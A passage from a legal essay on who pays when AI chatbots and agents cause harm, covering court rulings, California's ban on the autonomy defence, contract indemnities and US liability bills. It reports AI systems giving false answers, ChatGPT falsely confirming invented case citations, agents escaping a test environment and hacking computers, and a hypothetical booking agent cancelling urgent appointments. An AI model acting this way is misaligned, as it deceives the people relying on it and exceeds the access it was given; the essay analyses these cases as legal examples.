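Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for the bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. The same answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada made three arguments, and the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, rejected all of them:

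- Air Canada claimed that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.
- It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- It relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal could not consider them.

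Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. The tribunal found such a failure, but Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline that brought test results and a record of corrected errors might have had a better argument. The tribunal also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for "all the information on its website", which sounds like a stricter standard than negligence. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is weak support for either reading.

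A German case is closer to that of the booking agent. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), a cosmetic surgery clinic used a chatbot to schedule appointments and answer questions. The chatbot falsely told people that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records that the clinic's website had never made this claim about them. The site did advertise specialist titles for other doctors, so the chatbot may have confused the directors with them.

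In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026) and treated its answers as the clinic's own conduct (HÄRTING, *A chatbot gone astray*). The ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

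In a better-known ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, then ordered Google on 28 May to stop making false claims about two publishers. Google's search engine displays AI-written summaries above its links. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the word for "scam", the summary began "yes" and described dishonest practices. It had apparently confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

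Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so, like an ordinary search engine, should be liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the summary contained new statements in its own words. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is usually liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

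The judges were also concerned that if Google weren't liable for the summary, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the websites it was based on had never made the false claims.

The LG München I stated that this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault. The rule it applied gives people a right to have an interference stopped, but German law generally requires fault before it awards damages for such a wrong. Google could be ordered to stop the interference however careful it had been, but the order did not compensate the publishers. The publishers had also complained to Google beforehand, and the court left open whether a duty to check a summary might begin only with a complaint.

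*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on the view that a generative system's statements are the company's own, and also cites earlier rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. That seems premature. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) describes a ruling from 1 June in which a Berlin court declined to treat Google's summaries as its own commercial statements, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. The Berlin case was about trade marks and unfair competition, so the ruling may be compatible with the one from Munich. Google plans to appeal against the Munich ruling, according to *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026).

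The Hamm ruling is more relevant to a small operator, because the Munich judges relied partly on Google's control over its own algorithms, and a clinic that buys its model doesn't have that control. But even if a court followed Hamm and treated the cancellation as the booking clinic's own conduct, an order to stop would protect future patients but would not compensate Ms Smith for her loss.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

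California has dealt with one excuse by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, has three parts.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The system's level of autonomy may vary. The booking agent qualifies because it reads messages and changes a diary.

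Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies to both the clinic and the developer.

Subdivision (c) preserves the defendant's right to raise any other affirmative defence (a reason the claim fails even if the claimant proves her case), including evidence about causation or foreseeability. The defendant may also present evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity", meaning the share of fault that belongs to someone else.

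The law firm Baker Botts points out that this does not create strict liability. Ms Smith would still have to prove her claim. Subdivision (c) doesn't mention safeguards, but the clinic can still use them to show that it took reasonable care. In doing so it denies that it was negligent, and nothing in subdivision (b) prevents that.

| Argument | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to cancel by itself." | Barred |
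| "We wrote a clear prompt, tested the agent and installed the limit." | Allowed, as evidence of reasonable care |
| "The limit would not have saved this appointment, because nobody had marked it urgent." | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure." | Allowed, but hard to believe after four such failures in the first month |
| "The developer gave us a false failure rate." | Allowed, as evidence of the developer's fault |

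Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. If the lawyer's only evidence is that AI agents are unpredictable, she is restating the barred argument. Her argument would be stronger with evidence about the particular failure, such as a developer's test results that showed no sign of it.

The clinic also can't assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is almost certainly not a "person or entity". It can blame the developer, but this may not reduce what it initially has to pay Ms Smith. In California, a defendant that is partly at fault is generally liable for all of a victim's financial losses, and can then recover a contribution from the others at fault. It is liable only for its own share of losses such as pain and distress.

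### Duties that nobody can delegate

Some duties, which lawyers call *nondelegable*, stay with a person no matter who or what does the work. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Armour & Co* (1948) quotes the judge Benjamin Cardozo as saying that an employer whose business is too large to supervise in person must "stand or fall with those whom he selects to act for him". Cardozo distinguished this from vicarious liability, because the employer is liable for failing to carry out its own duty rather than for someone else's wrong.

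In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But the lawyers had to make a reasonable inquiry into what they filed, and asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citations did not count as one. A program that has produced a fake case may well produce a false confirmation too. The clinic would make the same mistake if it asked the agent every evening whether the agent had cancelled any urgent appointments but never checked the booking log.

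The fine also depended on bad faith, because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. A lawyer who had looked up each case in a legal database would have met the duty, so a duty can be nondelegable without being strict.

English courts have applied a stronger version to schools and hospitals, which can be liable when an outside contractor carelessly harms someone in their care. If courts extended this to appointments, the clinic would have to pay for the carelessness of a programmer it had hired from another company. It still wouldn't have to pay for a failure that occurred despite everyone's care.

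### The European Parliament's proposal

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable even when they were not at fault. An annex would have listed these systems. Operators could not have defended themselves by proving due diligence or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Only *force majeure*, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control, would have excused them.

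Operators of other AI systems could have avoided liability by proving due diligence. Under the proposal, this meant choosing a suitable system for the task, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and keeping it reliable by installing updates. As in California, they could not have used the system's autonomy as a defence.

The booking agent would probably have fallen into this lighter category, since moving appointments is much less dangerous than driving a car. The clinic's prompt alone would not have satisfied the test. A clinic that never checked the log would have failed the monitoring requirement, and one that gave the agent unnecessary permissions might have failed the requirement to put it into operation properly.

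The EU never adopted this plan. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept liability based on fault but made it easier for victims to prove their case. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, aimed mainly at manufacturers. It imposes no-fault liability for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Act gives operators duties but doesn't compensate victims. As the LG München I judges noted, the Act lets people complain to a supervising authority and leaves their other legal remedies unchanged. Whether an operator has to pay therefore still depends largely on national law.

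### Shavell's argument for strict liability

Strict liability would make even a careful clinic pay the 300 dollars a month that its patients still lose.

Under strict liability, the clinic would take much the same precautions. It would still install the limit and still refuse to spend 40,000 dollars on staff checks to save 300. But as the economist Steven Shavell explained in a 1980 article comparing the two rules, harm depends on the amount of the activity as well as the precautions taken. A careful driver who drives twice as far causes roughly twice as many accidents. Under negligence she doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite her care, so she ignores them when deciding how far to drive.

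Suppose the clinic considers having the agent invite patients to rearrange their appointments. This would fill gaps in the diary and earn the clinic 200 dollars a month, but it would also double the number of conversations about urgent appointments. Even with every reasonable precaution, patients' expected losses would rise by another 300 dollars a month. Under negligence, the clinic sends the invitations, because it gains 200 dollars and pays nothing towards those losses. If patients gain nothing from the invitations, the clinic and its patients are together 100 dollars a month worse off. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to pay for the extra losses and would end up 100 dollars a month worse off itself, so it doesn't send the invitations.

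A court could in theory reach the same result by holding that a careful clinic would not have sent the invitations. But the court would need to know what each use of the agent was worth, which judges rarely know. Under strict liability, the clinic makes the comparison itself, and it knows far more about its own business. For the same reason, it would look for cheap precautions before a patient's lawyer identified them.

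Strict liability wouldn't make the clinic stop using the agent altogether, because the agent saves it far more than 300 dollars in wages.

One weakness of the argument is that strict liability gives the people at risk less reason to limit their own activity, as Shavell recognised, although few would want patients to stop writing to their clinic. A bigger problem, as with negligence, is that patients may not claim. If only one in twenty does, the clinic pays 15 dollars a month in damages for the invitations instead of 300, and still sends them.

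Common-law courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, that remain dangerous even when people take care. They are unlikely to extend it to operating a booking agent without a statute.

### Deterred benefits and uninsurable risks

The example of the invitations depends on patients getting nothing from them. Suppose instead that patients valued the chance to rearrange their appointments at 500 dollars a month. The invitations would then be worth 700 dollars in total and cause 300 dollars of harm, so it would be better to send them. Yet under strict liability the clinic would compare its own 200 dollars with the 300 it would have to pay, and decide not to send them.

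Strict liability therefore discourages some useful services, and negligence encourages some harmful ones. Which error is worse depends on who receives the benefits. The objection to strict liability is weak for a business that can charge customers what a service is worth to them, because it can add the cost of compensation to the price. The objection is much stronger for a free clinic, which can't pass that cost on. A government could subsidise such clinics, which would keep them running without leaving injured patients uncompensated.

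The other objection is that operators may be unable to buy insurance. The clinic's ordinary failures should be insurable because they are small, fairly regular and mostly independent of one another. An insurer who trusted the figures could cover them for not much more than 300 dollars a month.

A failure that strikes many operators at once is harder to insure. Suppose a faulty update leads the agents at 100 clinics to postpone 200 urgent appointments each in one morning, which a limit on cancellations wouldn't stop. At 3,000 dollars an appointment, the losses come to 60 million dollars. If each clinic paid 300 dollars a month, the insurer would need about 167 years of premiums from all 100 clinics to cover them.

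Without insurance, strict liability may achieve little in such a disaster. Each clinic would owe 600,000 dollars. If a clinic had only 400,000, its patients would recover at most two thirds of their losses. The clinic would also have had less reason to prevent the disaster, because it could lose at most 400,000 dollars.

The European Parliament's proposal tried to deal with this by requiring operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance and by capping compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property. The caps would have made the risk easier to insure, but victims would have borne any losses above them. If insurers had still refused to cover a system, the insurance requirement would have effectively banned operators from running it.

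Neither measure deals with the update that caused the disaster. The developer is much better placed than a hundred small clinics to test an update, release it gradually and withdraw it. That is a good reason to make the developer bear losses of this kind, but not losses that arise because a clinic left its own diary unprotected.

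## When statutes and contracts move liability to someone else

A legislature could make the developer pay when its faulty update disrupts a hundred clinics, or the clinics could try to get the developer to promise this in a contract. Either would leave the clinics owing less than under the ordinary rules. The law or contract might also require the clinics to use certain safeguards. The liability would still move because of the law or contract, though it would be easy to attribute the change to the safeguards.

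### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves a person of responsibility because a machine is in control. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is the person who sits at the controls while an authorised system drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, she does not commit the driving offence that an ordinary driver would. If the car signals her to take over, she keeps her immunity for a set period while she does so. If she ignores the signal, her immunity ends with that period. She therefore has to stay awake and fit to drive, even though she needn't watch the road. She also keeps duties unrelated to how the car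 drives, such as insuring it, keeping it roadworthy and making sure children wear seat belts.

A company called the authorised self-driving entity, often the manufacturer, takes over responsibility for how the car drives. If the car speeds, neither the user nor the company is prosecuted for speeding, but a regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed.

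Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out whether a camera, a software update or the person in the driving seat caused the accident.

The user-in-charge's immunity depends directly on the system's authorisation and only indirectly on the quality of the software. George McGee, the Tesla driver who bent down to look for his phone, would have had no immunity under this scheme, because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required his attention. The user of an unauthorised system would also have no immunity, even if it drove better than every authorised one. The British government said in 2025 it expected the full scheme to be running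 in the second half of 2027.

No comparable law covers the clinic. To write one, a legislature would have to decide how reliable a booking agent must be, who checks it, which company takes over liability from the clinic and who pays the patients. Writing a prompt settles none of this, so the manager would be claiming the motorist's immunity without the authorisation that justifies it.

### An indemnity that requires a system prompt

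A prompt helps move liability in one well-known contract, Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment. Announced in 2023, it is an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. If a third party sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the output of a covered Microsoft AI product, Microsoft promises to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment or settlement.

When Microsoft extended the promise to its Azure OpenAI service, with which customers build their own applications, it required them to take several measures:

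- The application must have a system prompt that directs the model not to infringe copyright.
- The customer must test whether the application reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant problem, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone makes a claim.
- The customer must turn on certain filters, including ones that detect known protected text and attempts to get round the model's restrictions.

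The promise also did not protect a customer that disabled the safety systems, fed in material it had no right to use, or used the output in a way it knew or should have known was likely to infringe. It did not cover claims that the customer's use of the output in trade infringed a trade mark. Microsoft can add required measures and generally gives existing customers six months to adopt them, so an operator needs to check which version of the requirements applied when its application produced the disputed output.

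Suppose the clinic uses such an application to write a newsletter, and the newsletter reproduces most of a journalist's article. If the journalist sues, Microsoft pays as long as the clinic has met the conditions, but the clinic might have to pay for everything itself if it had deleted the line about copyright to make room for other text.

The prompt makes this difference even if the model would have copied the article with or without the instruction, because Microsoft has promised to pay only customers who include it. But even an excellent prompt gives the clinic no indemnity if it bought its model from a company that never offered one.

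The indemnity would not help with Ms Smith's heart appointment, because cancelling an appointment does not infringe copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers similar protection against copyright claims at about the same time as Microsoft. A developer can accept copyright risk fairly comfortably, since it chose the training data and can spread the cost of a few lawsuits over many customers. Promising to pay for anything an agent might do in a customer's diary would be much harder to price, because the developer doesn't know what permissions the customer will grant.

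### Terms that place responsibility on the customer

Other contract terms shift liability towards the operator. Dickinson Wright report that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter laws, claims in its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) that developers routinely use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or repair the underlying model.

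Anthropic's constitution for Claude is less one-sided, since it assigns some responsibility to operators who accept the company's usage policies and some to Anthropic. But it mainly describes how the model should behave, and a court would look to the agreement the operator accepted to determine who owes whom money.

The words "solely responsible" might prevent the clinic from suing the developer, but they don't necessarily oblige the clinic to reimburse the developer if Ms Smith sues the developer first. That would usually require an indemnity in the developer's favour. A manager who reads the contract should look for both provisions, and for any cap on what the developer must pay.

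A liability cap can leave the clinic with most of a loss even when the developer has accepted responsibility for it. Suppose the clinic pays the developer 500 dollars a month, and the developer accepts responsibility for faulty updates but limits its liability to one year's fees, or 6,000 dollars. If a faulty update postponed 200 urgent appointments and the clinic had to pay 600,000 dollars, the developer would contribute one per cent.

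An agent can accept such terms on the clinic's behalf. Dickinson Wright points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract that no human reviewed. If the booking agent signs up for a text-message service and clicks "I agree", the clinic may have accepted that company's liability terms. The clinic may have told the agent never to accept terms, but the company has no way of knowing that.

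### Why a contract doesn't bind the patient

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Two companies can decide how to divide a cost between themselves, and in some places they can give a third party a benefit that she can enforce, but they can't take away her right to sue either of them.

Suppose a court finds that the clinic and the developer both carelessly contributed to Ms Smith's loss of 3,000 dollars, and the law lets her collect the full amount from either. Without a contract, the clinic might pay her 3,000 dollars and recover half from the developer. If the clinic has agreed to be solely responsible, it may recover nothing. If Ms Smith sues the developer instead, and the clinic has promised to indemnify it, the developer pays her and then bills the clinic for 3,000 dollars. She receives the same amount in each case, and the contract affects only how the companies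 divide the loss.

This protects Ms Smith from a cleverly drafted contract, but she may still get nothing if the clinic can't pay and the developer was not at fault. If the clinic closes, the developer's right to reimbursement may also be worthless, which is one reason a wealthy developer might still worry about how its customers behave.

The clinic could try to make the patient a party by asking her to sign a waiver. Courts and legislatures distrust such waivers, especially in medicine, where a patient who needs treatment is in a poor position to bargain. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence claims that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury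 caused by its negligence.

A notice about the agent's weaknesses is different, because it informs Ms Smith of a risk without asking her to give up a claim.

### Defences for following a recognised framework

Some American states also offer *safe harbours*, rules that protect people from a particular legal claim or penalty if they meet certain conditions. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbours for companies that follow practices such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also reports that other states have proposed making developers and deployers jointly liable.

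The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans several deliberate abuses, such as developing a system intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers the violation through feedback or testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts, provided the defendant substantially complies with NIST's guidance or another recognised framework. Adopting a framework therefore does not protect a company that never looks for violations.

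The defence would not help the clinic against Ms Smith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and individuals have no right to sue under it, so the defence applies to the state's penalties and not to a patient's negligence claim. The clinic could still offer its compliance with the framework as evidence of reasonable care, but it could do that without a safe harbour.

Utah provides a narrower defence in a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. A supplier can use it against certain claims if it has written a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The clinic probably couldn't use this defence, because its agent books appointments and doesn't provide therapy. Utah also bars a defence, as California does in section 1714.46. A business accused of breaking Utah's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI committed the violation.

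Safe harbours appeal to small operators because a framework gives the clinic's manager a list of tasks, which is easier to act on than an instruction to "take reasonable care". If following the framework also protects the clinic, she has a good reason to finish the list.

She may finish the list without protecting anyone. In its framework, NIST advises organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The clinic could record "agent cancels urgent appointments" in a risk register, rate the risk and discuss it every quarter without restricting the agent's access to the diary. A safe harbour covering negligence claims might then protect the clinic better than the 6,000-dollar limit would have protected its patients.

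A legislature can reduce this danger by making compliance relevant but not decisive. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, does this for product-safety rules. Under the bill, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule counts as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. If the product complies, a court may consider that but can still find it defective.

### The AI LEAD Act and operators

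U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and place most of the liability on developers. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) quotes Hawley comparing AI systems to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child.

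Under the bill, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about it, and for breaking an express promise about what the system does. It would also be strictly liable for selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill counts unexpected behaviours as part of a system's design, so a developer would struggle to argue that it never designed the model to misread "forget it".

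An operator would normally be liable as a developer only if it caused the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use, or if it made a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated.

Under the bill, a safeguard would have a direct legal effect, because a modification that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk is not a substantial one. The clinic could therefore add "never cancel an urgent appointment" to the prompt, or install the hard limit, without becoming a developer. If the manager instead told the agent to decide which chest pains needed an ambulance, she might change the agent's purpose enough to take on a developer's liability.

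The protection is useful because operators might otherwise be afraid to modify the system. But it only ensures that adding a safeguard doesn't make the clinic's legal position worse. It doesn't relieve a clinic with a good prompt of further responsibility.

Under the bill's more generous rule for operators, the court must dismiss the operator from the case on request if the developer is a party, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, unless the operator misused or substantially modified the system. Dismissal depends much more on using the system as its developer intended than on using it carefully, so the rule covers a clinic that took every precaution and apparently also one that wrote no prompt and never read the booking log.

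That seems a poor fit for Ms Smith's case. The clinic could have protected the diary for 6,000 dollars, including testing, and the developer had never seen it. Her claim against the developer might also fail. To prove a defective design, she would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which could be difficult if every available model occasionally ignores an instruction. She could probably still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, because *S. 2937* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would displace state law only where the two conflict. The clinic's lawyer might argue that suing an operator whom the federal law dismisses creates such a conflict.

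If the developer can't pay or is beyond the court's reach, the operator may instead be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, including for defects that no amount of care could have prevented. A clinic that chose a model from a nearly bankrupt company to save 50 dollars a month might be held liable in that company's place. The bill lets the operator seek reimbursement for the developer's share, but a developer with no money can't pay it.

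The bill would also restrict the contracts described above. A developer's contract with an operator could not waive any right or "unreasonably limit[] liability" for harm the system causes, and any term that did so would be unenforceable. The same rule would apply to the terms that developers and operators give their users. A blanket statement that the clinic is solely responsible would be open to challenge, but a cap on liability might survive if a court thought it reasonable.

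The bill also defines harm to include financial injury, so Ms Smith could claim for lost wages even if her heart condition got no worse. It would apply to any action begun after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. She would have four years to sue from the time she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

The AI LEAD Act may never become law. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act also moves towards product liability. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*, it would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

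Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, would move liability in the opposite direction. According to the congressional text, a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a learned professional used the product to serve a client, provided the developer published the product's known limitations and ways of failing and kept this information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. If a doctor relied on a wrong AI diagnosis, her patient could then have nobody else to sue. The rule would probably not cover the clinic's booking agent, since a receptionist moving an appointment is not providing a learned professional service.

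### The proposals that followed the breach

The Hugging Face breach drew attention to a problem that product liability only partly addresses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional unauthorised access to a computer, but a company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into one may not have intended that access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worries that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anybody being liable under existing law.

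Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss. It would make a developer liable, under both criminal and civil law, if the developer knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

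Under this bill, a developer's liability would depend on whether it had reasonable safeguards. Deciding what counts as "reasonable" would probably raise most of the same questions as a negligence case. Alignment training might count as one reasonable safeguard, but it is hard to imagine it being enough for a company that already knew its agents had escaped a test environment.

The test for operators leaves unclear who has to be reckless. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it isn't clear that software can do this. In a newspaper article quoted by MeriTalk, Hawley wrote that users would be liable when they deployed agents recklessly, which makes more sense because it concerns a person's decision. On that reading, an operator's prompt is evidence that could help either side. The instruction "Never access a computer without permission" shows that the operator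 tried to prevent hacking, but also that the operator had considered the possibility. That would count against an operator who then gave the agent stolen passwords.

The bill would make no difference to Ms Smith. The clinic gave the agent permission to change its diary, so a mistaken cancellation isn't hacking, however much it harms her.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is stricter towards developers. It is a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to the Targeted News Service copy of her announcement, dated 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Better alignment training would then reduce how often a developer had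 to pay, but it would not be a defence if an agent caused harm anyway.

| Proposal | When the operator pays | When the developer pays | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | If it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or the developer can't be made to pay | If it was careless, broke an express promise or sold a defective system | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to a Senate committee |
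| AI Agent Accountability Act | If it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | If it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The proposal is aimed at developers | Even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 |

News reports differ on how far the AI Agent Accountability Act has progressed. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while MeriTalk and Dickinson Wright say that the senators announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes" and said that no federal statute on liability for AI agents existed. Congress had been out of session before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law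 regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports legal experts' doubts about whether existing law can support this approach. There are few precedents on who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes, or on how careful its developer has to be. An operator that expects the developer to be liable is therefore relying on a rule that American law has not clearly adopted.

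### Whether the duty to answer moves with the bill

If one of these rules required the developer to pay Ms Smith her 3,000 dollars, the clinic might feel that the matter was closed. In one respect it would be, since she has no reason to care who pays her.

But if the developer paid her, she still wouldn't know why the clinic let the agent cancel heart appointments, or whether anyone checked the log that evening. She would also still need an appointment, which the developer can't provide.

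The law can move some of the duty to answer for harm to someone else. Britain's scheme for self-driving cars requires the authorised company to explain to a regulator how the car drove, which seems right because the person in the driving seat may know only that the car hit something. But if the car has hit a cyclist, that person should still stop, call an ambulance and tell the cyclist which company to contact, even though the law no longer holds her responsible for the offence.

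It also matters who agreed to the change. The cyclist had no personal say in the Automated Vehicles Act, but it was passed by a legislature that has to consider cyclists as well as carmakers, and it provides for someone to compensate injured cyclists. A contract between the clinic and the developer has much less authority over Ms Smith. Someone who owes a bank money can't transfer the debt to his cousin unless the bank agrees. In the same way, the clinic owes Ms Smith an answer, and it can't end that obligation through a contract with the developer without her consent.

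Moving the liability can even make it harder for the clinic to answer to its patients. Companies that promise an indemnity commonly insist, as liability insurers do, on controlling the legal defence, and forbid the customer to admit fault or settle without permission. The manager may want to phone Ms Smith, tell her what the log shows and apologise, but the clinic could lose its cover if she does. She should raise this before signing, and ask for a term that lets the clinic promptly tell patients what happened, offer them another appointment and apologise.
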